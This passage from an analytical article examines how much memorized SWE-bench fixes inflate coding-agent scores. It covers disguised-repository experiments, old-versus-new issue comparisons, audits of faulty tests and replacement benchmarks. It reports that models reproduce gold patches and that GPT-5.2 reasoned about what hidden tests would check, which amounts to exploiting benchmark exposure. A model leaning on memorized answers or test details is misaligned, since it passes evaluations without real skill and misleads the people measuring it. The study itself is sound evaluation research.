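| A held-out issue from the same project | No | Yes | Yes |
| A held-out issue from an unfamiliar project | No | No | Yes |
| Only the ID of a SWE-bench task | Yes | Hardly | No |

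The most important control is a set of held-out issues from the same project. If a model does better on old tasks than on these issues, neither knowledge of the project nor clever guessing should explain the difference, provided the two sets are otherwise alike. Their fixes should be of similar length and change similar numbers of files, and they should contain hints equally often. The projects' layouts should also have stayed the same, or the evaluator should accept old paths. The difference in performance between the held-out issues in the second and third rows then measures the value of knowing the project.

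No study described here does all of this. Liang and colleagues come closest. They used newer issues from the same projects, but some of those issues may be older than the models' training cutoffs. Prathifkumar and colleagues used tasks from after the cutoff, but from other projects. Gemini's answer about usernames is probably the strongest single piece of evidence, because the prompt contained almost nothing to reason from. But it concerns only one task, so it can't show how common such recall is.

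### From recall to a higher score

Recall raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. Suppose a model can recall a share $m$ of the tasks, and passes these with probability $p$ when the memory helps it and $q$ when it has to manage without. The score then rises by

$$m\,(p-q).$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues found patch or test recall of 18%. If $m$ has that value and a model solves every task it remembers, memory adds 0.9 points to its score when it would have solved 95% of those tasks anyway, and 10.8 points when it would have solved 40%. The smaller gain may be closer to the truth for strong models, because short fixes are the easiest to remember and usually the easiest to work out.

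A model can also remember a fix and still fail the task, as GPT-5.2 did when it copied Augustin's condition into the wrong place. A model that reproduces an answer after 15 turns of questioning by GPT-5 may never recall it during a normal run, in which nobody asks whether it has seen the task before. Remembering a file's name helps even less, since an agent can usually find the file with a quick search.

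The probes can also miss memories that help a model solve tasks. A model may be unable to recite a patch from its ID but still choose the right change at once when it sees the surrounding code. To measure how much memory adds to a score, an evaluator has to compare how many tasks the model solves with and without the help of memory.

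## How much familiarity adds to the score

To find out what exposure is worth, one would compare two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy has the real model's training data, and the other has the same data without the material that reveals the answers:

$$\text{inflation} = R_{\text{exposed}} - R_{\text{unexposed}}$$

where $R$ is the resolve rate. Only the first copy exists. Training a leading model a second time would be extremely expensive, and it isn't obvious what to leave out. A developer could remove the SWE-bench dataset, but Augustin's two lines are also in every copy of Django made since his fix. Removing Django altogether would take away the answers, and with them a general knowledge of Django that many human web programmers also have.

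Researchers therefore estimate $R_{\text{unexposed}}$ indirectly. They disguise the old tasks, replace them with new ones, or remove the tasks that a model seems to have memorized. All of these methods change something besides exposure, so the main difficulty is working out how much of the drop in score comes from lost familiarity.

### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues, who also ran the recall tests with human judges, built a program called SchrodingerRepo that presents a task in an unfamiliar form. It makes four kinds of change, which they call levels.

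Level 1 rewrites the issue. One language model paraphrases and reorders the text, and another checks that nothing essential has gone missing.

Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions, but not Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. For example, Django's `QuerySet`, a class that represents a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" can become "Ledger" in other names too. The container keeps the real names. A translator between the agent and the container replaces them in everything the agent reads, and restores the real names in the agent's commands before they run.

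Level 3 shuffles the functions and classes within the files that the gold patch touches. Some Python definitions must come before others, so the program works out these dependencies and then picks a random order that satisfies them.

Level 4 uses an AI agent to rewrite the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

Levels 3 and 4 alter real files, which could break the task, so Chen, Yang and colleagues ran the tests on every altered repository and kept only those where the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. People also inspected 100 random tasks per level to confirm that the task was the same and that the agent had equivalent information.

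The agents used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and worked on three differently disguised versions of each task. The average resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | Original | Issue rewritten | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
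| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | | | | | 42.3% |

Making all four changes together lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Most of the drop came from renaming. Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes did, and it accounts for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost. Rewriting the issue made almost no difference, so these models evidently don't rely on recognizing its exact wording.

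The task django-11999 shows how renaming slows an agent down. Django creates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for certain database fields, and a new version had begun to overwrite programmers' own methods of that name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder with Django's database code and found the faulty line at once. In the disguised one, where the corresponding name was `render_%s_label`, it listed folders, read tests and configuration files, and reproduced the bug before it submitted the same patch. This took 217 actions, compared with 37 in the original.

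More than 80% of the extra actions in the two models analysed in detail went into this kind of exploration. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions to 100, and it read about 3.7 million tokens per task instead of 1 million. Every run was limited to 250 actions, so some agents may have failed because they ran out before finishing a fix they were able to write.

### Do new names make any task harder?

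An agent with no memory of Django would probably also do worse after the renaming, because the name `QuerySet` suggests database queries even to a programmer who has never seen Django, while `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. GPT-5.4-mini also lost 4 of its 70 points from renaming on questions about Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. But those projects are public as well, so the model may have been familiar with them.

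A model can also still use some of what it remembers despite the disguise. If it recognizes a bug from its description, it may recall how the developers fixed it and only have to find the renamed code. The drop in score could therefore be larger or smaller than the true inflation.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 held-out tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% on both the original and the disguised tasks. They conclude that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder.

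However, 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes under the disguise, and losing the same share of 19 would mean about 4.5 fewer tasks. Whether a loss of that size would show up depends on how much scores vary between runs. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran each model five times on an earlier set of about 105 tasks. For models that scored between 11% and 22%, their standard errors imply that a single run's score has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, or nearly three tasks in 110.

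The disguised score is presumably an average of three runs, as on Verified, but Chen, Yang and colleagues don't say how many runs the original score is based on. The table therefore gives the chances for one run of each kind and for three:

| | One run each | Three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 3.9 tasks | 2.3 tasks |
| If the true loss is 4.5 tasks: chance of a significant drop (5% level) | 21% | 52% |
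| If the true loss is 4.5 tasks: chance of no drop at all | 12% | 2% |
| If the true loss is half as large: chance of no drop at all | 28% | 16% |

The experiment was therefore too small to detect a proportionate loss reliably. The result is still useful because a full loss of 4.5 tasks would rarely have produced no drop, but a loss half that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

The number of actions is more informative because it uses all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. On the held-out tasks, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 8%, compared with 76% on Verified. If the new names had mainly been confusing, the model should have searched much longer on the held-out tasks too. Some of this difference may come from the size of the projects, since an agent needs fewer steps to search a small one. But most of GPT-5.4-mini's drop on Verified probably reflects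 lost familiarity.

That familiarity might not include any memory of the fixes. Renaming also stops a model from using its general knowledge of where things are in Django, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of memorized fixes. The distinction matters for judging whether a model has memorized the answers, but it matters less to a company that plans to use an agent on its own private code, where neither kind of knowledge would help.

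### Old issues and new ones

The other obvious approach is to compare old tasks with newer ones, as Jimenez and colleagues did in the original SWE-bench paper. They split their tasks at the start of 2023 and gave the models the files that needed editing. Most models except GPT-4 did about equally well on tasks from before and after that date, and the paper concludes that difficulty didn't correlate with the issue's date. But even with those files, the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so the comparison could have detected only a very strong effect of memory.

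Later comparisons found large gaps between scores on the original benchmark and scores on newer issues. Aleithan and colleagues built *SWE-Bench+* from 548 issues dated November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They report that GPT-4 with the SWE-agent scaffold scored 12.47% on the original benchmark and 0.55% on the new tasks.

These two numbers measure different things. The first counts every patch recorded as passing the tests, while the second counts only the three patches that the researchers also judged correct by hand. Their published counts allow a fairer comparison:

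| GPT-4 with SWE-agent | Original SWE-bench | *SWE-Bench+* |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 12.47% | 3.6% or 5.8% |
| Also judged correct by hand | 3.97% | 0.55% |

The new tasks have two possible pass rates because the paper's categories add up to 20 patches, but it gives the total as 32. The paper also gives 5.49% in one place, but its count of 91 correct patches among 2,294 tasks works out to 3.97%.

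GPT-4 still did worse on the new tasks by either measure, but two weaker systems did better. GPT-3.5 with a simple retrieval scaffold solved 0.17% of the old tasks, and its patches passed the tests on 20 of the 548 new ones, or 3.6%. GPT-4 with the same scaffold rose from 1.31% to 4.2%. A lack of exposure can't have helped them, so the two sets must differ in other ways. Most of these passing patches changed the wrong files or functions, which suggests that the new tests were easy to pass by accident. The new set also has no Django tasks, which make up more than a third of the original. The drop from 12.47% to 0.55% therefore isn't a usable estimate of contamination.

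In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison by running the same agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, with the same settings on Verified and SWE-bench-Live. The agent solved 43.20% of Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, a collection of 1,319 issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, meaning tuned so closely to its tasks that they do worse elsewhere.

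A gap this large could also arise without contamination. OpenAI screened Verified by hand, while Zhang and colleagues built their set automatically. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the full benchmark, although the tasks in both are equally old and public. The lack of hand screening could explain much of Claude's lower score on the new tasks.

The new fixes are also long. The average gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, although the median is 24 lines in two files. Claude solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, which is higher than its overall rate on Verified. It solved fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines or at least three files. A fair test would compare fixes of equal length, but Zhang and colleagues don't break down the Verified result this way.

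They did look at dates and projects within their own set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resolve rate showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. The model came out in February 2025, so its training data may have included many of the earlier fixes, apparently without much benefit.

The comparison between projects is more suggestive. Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, and 18.89% of the other 1,103. The SWE-bench projects are more than three times as large on average, which would normally make their tasks harder. But with so few tasks, the four-point difference has a standard error of about three points, so it may be due to chance. The 216 tasks don't include any from Django either, and 142 of them come from two projects, matplotlib and pylint.

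### The same models on fresh tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues tested seven open models, with the same scaffold and prompts, on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did better on Verified, by 1.7 to 18.4 points. Here too, the new tasks had only automatic quality checks, and they acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

A fault in the tasks should affect two versions of the same model about equally. DeepSeek V3 is useful for this reason, because Badertdinov and colleagues tested both its December 2024 and its March 2025 version:

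| Tasks | December version | March version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 39.7% | +4.5 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.1% | 21.7% | +2.6 |
| SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | 21.9% | 21.3% | −0.6 |

The newer version improved by 4.5 points on the old tasks but by only about one point on the new ones combined. The 3.4-point difference could come from memorized fixes, or from training on SWE-bench-style tasks, which would make the model better at such tasks without showing it the answers. Variation between runs alone gives this difference a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty.

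SWE-rebench also allows comparisons between months. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% on the January tasks to 26.7% on the March and April tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues say it was the only model with a noticeable decline. Nine of the 13 models and settings did slightly better on the later tasks. Each set has little more than 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could explain GPT-4.1's 4.4-point drop.

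Comparing raw scores on old and new tasks can overstate the effect of familiarity. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the tasks from March 2026, a gap of almost 30 points. The full disguise, which removed the familiar names and code, lowered its Verified score to 35.6% and so narrowed the gap by only 11 points. The model may still have remembered some of the disguised tasks, but most of the remaining 18 points probably come from the newer tasks being harder or less carefully checked.

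### Rescoring without the remembered tasks

A company can also flag patches that are suspiciously similar to the gold patch and recalculate the score without those tasks. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that its screens had flagged "a subset of problems" in its SWE-bench evaluations, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them.

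*SWE Atlas* describes the flagged tasks as left out of Anthropic's headline scores, but in the footnote, the exclusion is a separate check. According to the blog post, Anthropic reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without saying which tasks it had flagged or what the score would be without them. The effect on Opus 4.7's score is therefore unknown. The lead holds, but that is little help in estimating the effect, because memory could have raised both models' scores by ten points without changing the gap between them.

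In its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a task for all the models if any model's patch exceeded a chosen probability of being memorized. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every threshold Anthropic tried. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement between the two models, at least if the screen catches most memorized patches. But this analysis again measures only the lead, so it doesn't establish how much memorization raised either model's score.

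Even a published score without the flagged tasks would leave a wide range. Let $r$ be the model's overall resolve rate, $f$ the share of tasks flagged, and $s$ the model's resolve rate on the flagged tasks. The score can then be recalculated in two ways:

$$\text{flagged tasks removed: } \frac{r - fs}{1-f} \qquad\qquad \text{flagged tasks counted as failures: } r - fs$$

Suppose a model solves 90% of all tasks, and a screen flags 10% of all tasks, all of which the model solved. Removing the flagged tasks lowers the score to 88.9%, and counting them as failures lowers it to 80%. The first score is right if, without memory, the model would have done as well on the flagged tasks as on the others, and the second is right if it could not have solved any of them. For a strong model, the true score is probably closer to the first, because the model could work out many of the remembered fixes anyway.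 But a screen alone can't show which score is closer, since it checks only the finished patch.

### Copied code in newer benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks also include overlap checks. *SWE Atlas* compares successful patches with the gold patches. It divides the number of added lines the two share by the number added in either, so a value of 1 would mean that both add exactly the same lines. On refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

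Refactoring often means moving existing code to another file. Two programmers who move the same function will both add its lines, even if neither has seen the other's work, so an overlap of one half is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. The paper finds no sign that models reproduced whole gold patches, though a few copied ones could go unnoticed in an average.

The evidence of copying is much stronger for the whole programs that agents write in *E2E-SWE*, where most of three Claude models' code matched the original on some tasks. The paper also compares how often the models solved these high-overlap tasks and the rest. The last column, calculated from its figures, shows how much each model's overall score would change if it had solved the high-overlap tasks only as often as the others:

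| Model | Tasks with over half overlap | Resolve rate compared with other tasks | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | +9.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | +5.3 points | +0.7 points |

Even the 9.6-point difference could be due to chance, because each model had only about 25 high-overlap tasks. Copying may have helped so little because the benchmark's makers wrote new specifications and tests, so an agent that remembers the original program still has to adapt it. However, these small estimates are based on the assumption that, without its memory, the model would have solved the high-overlap tasks as often as the rest. If Opus 5 could not have solved any of them without memory, then memory would have added about 10 points to its score.

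The other models copied far less. Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded 50% overlap on two tasks and Kimi K3 on four. The highest overlap on any task was 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even models from the same company can differ greatly in how much they reproduce, as Opus 4.6 and its successors do.

### Estimates for individual models

The best-supported figure is for GPT-5.4-mini. Familiarity with the projects and their fixes probably accounts for up to 11 points of its 46.8% score on Verified. The true figure could be much lower, because the control with 19 solved tasks does not rule out that the disguise itself caused much of the drop.

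GPT-5.1 dropped 8.4 points and DeepSeek-v4-Flash dropped 6.0, but there is no control for either. GPT-5.4-mini's control can't be used for them, because unfamiliar code affects the models differently. DeepSeek explores far more by default, which may be why it lost the least.

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's drop of 14.4 points was measured only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage in the recall tests, which would be expected to show the largest loss. If its score had not dropped at all on the other 200 tasks, the loss over all 500 would be 8.6 points. The drop across all of Verified is therefore probably between 8.6 and 14.4 points, and some of it may again come from less meaningful names.

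The comparisons of old and new issues don't provide a usable estimate of the total that familiarity adds to any model's score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differences in screening and in the length of the fixes could account for much of the 24-point gap between old and new issues. For DeepSeek V3, the comparisons suggest only that about three points of its improvement on Verified between December and March didn't carry over to new tasks.

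None of these experiments measures how much familiarity inflates the highest scores on Verified, such as the 97.0% that Vals AI reported for Claude Opus 5. A model that strong might cope with a renamed project without losing many tasks, as DeepSeek mostly did. But Opus 5 reproduced far more of the original code in *E2E-SWE* than most of its competitors, so renaming may also lower its score more. Running SchrodingerRepo on Opus 5 would help to settle the question. The control would also be more informative than GPT-5.4-mini's, because a stronger model should solve many more than 19 of the 110 held-out tasks, making a proportionate drop easier to see.

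## Tests that reward knowing the original fix

Remembering the original fix raises an agent's score most on tasks it would otherwise fail. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified are hard even though the bug is simple, because the hidden tests check a detail that the issue never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug in its own way fails those tests, but one that remembers the original fix can supply the missing detail.

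A test in a pull request only has to confirm that one particular fix works and warn the developers if a later change breaks it. Calling the new function directly or comparing an error message word for word is convenient, and it doesn't harm the project because nobody is going to submit a second fix for the same bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) also says that these tests validate a specific change and don't define a general standard for solving the task. SWE-bench nevertheless uses them as that standard.

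In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the original benchmark, a user reports that a text-processing tool ignores its `copy` option. An agent might reasonably make the option work, but the developers decided to retire it. The test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the agent can't see. OpenAI hired developers in 2024 to screen out such tasks, but many got through.

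### OpenAI's audit of Verified

For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The numbers of tasks below follow from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
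|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test, which demands one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Underspecified prompt, which omits behaviour that the tests check | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks pyreverse to read type hints, so that a diagram can show a parameter's type even when its default value is `None`. The developers wrote a new function for this, `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports it by name:

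```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If an agent gives its function another name, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file, however good the diagrams are. The issue doesn't mention the name. An agent could guess it, since the same module has a function called `get_visibility`, but it has no reason to think the name matters.

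The prompt for sympy-18199 is underspecified because it contains only one of the three issues that the tests cover. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions of $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, and the issue in the prompt reports that it misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. The pull request also resolved two other issues about this function, and according to its release note, the function now supports composite (non-prime) values of $p$. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

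Remembering the original fix could help a model with either task. For pylint-4551, it needs to remember one function name. For sympy-18199, it's enough to remember that the developers also handled composite moduli, since a capable model could then write that code itself. Its patch might share almost no lines with the gold patch, so a check for copied code could miss this kind of recall.

### A parameter from a later release

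GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. It lets programmers build web forms that can change existing database records but not add new ones.

GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter, which was introduced in Django 4.1, was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It identified the repository as a development version of Django 4.1, concluded that the code might be older than the parameter, and chose to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

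OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 may not have memorized any of the gold patch, and any programmer who had used Django 4.1 might know the parameter too. Knowing it would be a fair advantage in everyday work, but it weakens the task as a test of skill, because a model that already knows the new parameter's name has a much easier problem to solve.

OpenAI doesn't publish the reasoning for the other 30 tasks, so some of the solutions may be lucky guesses or the result of unusually thorough work. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. Memory didn't necessarily produce that rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

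OpenAI concluded that progress on Verified increasingly reflects exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The audit is good evidence that many of the remaining tasks are faulty. The evidence that exposure drives the scores is weaker. It consists of the 31 tasks, one excerpt of reasoning and the recall probe, and includes no estimate of how the same models would score without that exposure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in July after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

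### The 83.6% ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be

$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

A model that solved none of the 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, by solving the other 418. In February 2026 the best score was just below this, at 80.9%. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs. That is 469.5 tasks per run, so even if the model solved all 418 of the other tasks, it solved at least 51.5 of the faulty ones on average. Vals AI later reported 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which means it solved at least 67 of the faulty tasks, if that run used all 500 tasks.

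So the ceiling isn't a strict limit. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong model can pass some of them without having seen the fix. An agent that repairs related problems near the reported bug may pass tests for behaviour that the prompt left out. But even if Opus 5 solved all 33 tasks in the "underspecified" and "other" groups this way, it still passed at least 34 of the 49 overly strict tests. Some of those may require the choice that most programmers would make anyway, and a model may be able to infer what others require from the project's existing code. Recall probably accounts for part of the rest, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

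Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview offers some evidence of memorization. When Anthropic added the tasks that showed signs of memorization back in, two older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that the older models couldn't solve. On one task from the three SWE-bench versions Anthropic screened, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. With a test like the one in pylint-4551, reproducing those functions could turn a fail into a pass. Anthropic still concludes that memorization doesn't explain the model's gains, partly because it also improved on private benchmarks.

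The count of 82 is uncertain. OpenAI chose the sample for its difficulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, though those can also contain faults. For example, a task never entered the audit if o3 passed its overly strict test every time by remembering an unstated detail. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82, so one can't simply add 6.2 points to the ceiling.

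### Why estimates range from 5% to 23%

Other researchers have also estimated how much of Verified is faulty. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, and Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, covered all 500 tasks, while OpenAI and Brand and Denain, who wrote for Epoch AI, examined only hard ones:

| Study | Method | Faulty share of Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Checked 40 unsolved tasks by hand and extrapolated | 5–10% |
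| Wang and colleagues | Compared every issue with its pull request by hand | 13.6% |
| OpenAI | Had at least six engineers review each of 138 hard tasks | At least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Had two AI models compare every issue with its tests | 23% |

Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved in 2025, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) to be invalid. Assuming the same rate for all 85, they estimated that about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Their estimate rises to 10% if the rate also applies to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved.

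The 10% corresponds to 50 invalid tasks. If those are 35% of the hard tasks, there would be about 143 hard tasks, close to the number OpenAI audited. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the share of hard tasks that reviewers considered faulty, 35% or 59.4%.

Chance is unlikely to explain this, since 14 invalid tasks out of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either. They rejected one task because its tests covered negative minutes as well as the negative hours described in the issue. More likely, six engineers notice more than one or two readers do, especially when the fault is a single name in an import. OpenAI also had 64 attempts at each task, and a failed attempt can reveal a valid solution that the tests reject.

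Wang and colleagues looked instead for pull requests that don't match their issues. Twelve of their 68 cases resemble sympy-18199, where the pull request resolves several issues but the prompt describes only one. In 30 cases, the original fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug. An agent may still pass such a task, so 13.6% isn't an estimate of the share of tasks that are unfair.

Aggarwal and Hu used a stricter standard. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's issue and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as faulty only if both models answered no. In a trial on tasks with known labels, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. The trial used clear cases, so the method is probably less accurate on borderline tasks.

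One flagged task, django-16667, concerns a date form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the code to return the text `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions. The form already returns the user's input for other invalid dates, so the obvious fix is to do the same for an enormous year, but a patch that does this fails the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) examined 15 submitted patches for this task and found that 13 extended the existing error handling.

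To see whether the tests were rejecting good patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 points, to each of the top 30 leaderboard submissions' scores. Those gains are upper limits, because loosened tests also let some wrong patches through. When they had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

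The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. That is about 36 flagged tasks per submission, worth 7.3 points. Recalling unstated details added at most 7.3 points on the flagged tasks, and probably much less, because agents often make the same choice as the developers without having seen their fix.

Agents don't always use a public fix, even when they need it to pass the test. The issue for pylint-4661 asks pylint to stop storing its data in `~/.pylint.d` and names `~/.local/share` as the right place, but the test requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the top 30 submissions solved this task, but all 30 patches passed once Claude loosened the test, so if any of the models remembered the original fix, they didn't use it.

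### Tests that accept wrong patches

Hidden tests can also be too weak, which raises scores. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for cases where an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference.

In seaborn-3010, a function that fits a curve to data has to ignore missing values. In the original test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, which passes that test but causes an error if only an x value is missing.

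The extra tests showed that 26 tasks in Verified had insufficient tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the grading program had misread test names in 271 of the 500 tasks. For one Django test, it had recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name. Fixing the names and adding the new tests turned 169 passes into failures and changed the rank of 11 of 45 leaderboard entries. Scores changed little, with the leader falling from 55% to 53.6%.

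A follow-up, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found far more wrong patches. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each gold patch affects, including lines that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and new tests to catch them. The enlarged test sets rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted from the top 30 agents. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The agents lost an average of 14.56 points, compared with 0.70 points on the tests from *UTBoost*.

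The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that some, in 53 tasks, were too strict because they required details of the gold patch. They corrected these tests. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) and the average loss is 11.2 points. These estimates are safer because they don't depend on the corrections.

Even the main example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable. In django-10973, an agent has to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The gold patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five agents' patches omit this step and fail a new test that uses a non-text password. Their code would fail if the password were stored as a number, but the issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention that case. A model that has memorized the gold patch would include the conversion anyway.

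Strengthening the tests can increase the advantage of an agent that remembers the gold patch. The gold patch defines correct behavior, so a copy of it will pass any added test that an independent solution might fail. Memory helps less when tests are weak, because an agent can pass them with an incomplete fix of its own.

TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code originally solved 394 tasks. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* reject its patches for 83 of them, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accept its patches for 45 tasks it had failed. Correcting for both weak and overly strict tests therefore gives 356 tasks, or 71.2%. The true number may be lower, because some of the 45 added patches may be wrong, or higher, because the stronger tests may have rejected some correct patches.

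## Replacement benchmarks and how they age

SWE-bench Verified's fixes are public and half of its tasks date from 2020 or earlier, which better tests wouldn't change. Several groups have therefore built replacements. Some collect recent issues, some use code that AI companies are less likely to train on, and others write new tasks or reconstruct them from people's sessions with coding agents.

### Collecting recent issues automatically

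The most direct way to avoid contamination is to test a model on issues newer than the model. New models keep appearing, so someone has to keep collecting issues and installing the projects they come from. Doing this by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 200 hours of manual work on the environments of SWE-Gym, an earlier set of 2,438 tasks. They automated the work for their own benchmark, SWE-bench-Live.

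SWE-bench-Live started from 8,577 Python repositories with more than 1,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Of these, 2,609 had enough issues and pull requests, consisted mostly of Python and had a valid open-source licence. As in SWE-bench, a script then looked for pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the tests, but it accepted only issues from 2024 onwards.

An AI system called RepoLaunch builds a separate environment for each task. One agent reads the project's installation instructions, picks a container image with a suitable Python version, and enters commands until the tests run. It uses error messages and sometimes a web search to correct its mistakes. A second agent then runs the tests and reports any failures to the first. Once the tests pass, apart from a few tolerable failures, RepoLaunch stores the container as an image.

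Pip can install only packages that existed when the task's commit was made, which prevents dependency drift in the first build. Finally, the program runs the tests several times with and without the gold patch and drops tasks with inconsistent results. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and Zhang and colleagues planned to add more every month.

SWE-rebench has a similar design but saves effort on building the environments. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests and kept 153,400 candidates. A language model reads each project's installation files, writes up to three recipes, and corrects them if they fail. All tasks from the same minor version of a project, such as 1.2, share one recipe. This process produced at least one working task in 31% of the repositories. The program also records the exact version of every installed package, which SWE-bench's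 recipes generally don't. The full collection has 21,336 tasks, 294 of which made up the first benchmark.

SWE-rebench compares each issue's date with the model's release date and marks any result that includes issues from before the release. This is stricter than using the training cutoff, which comes before the release.

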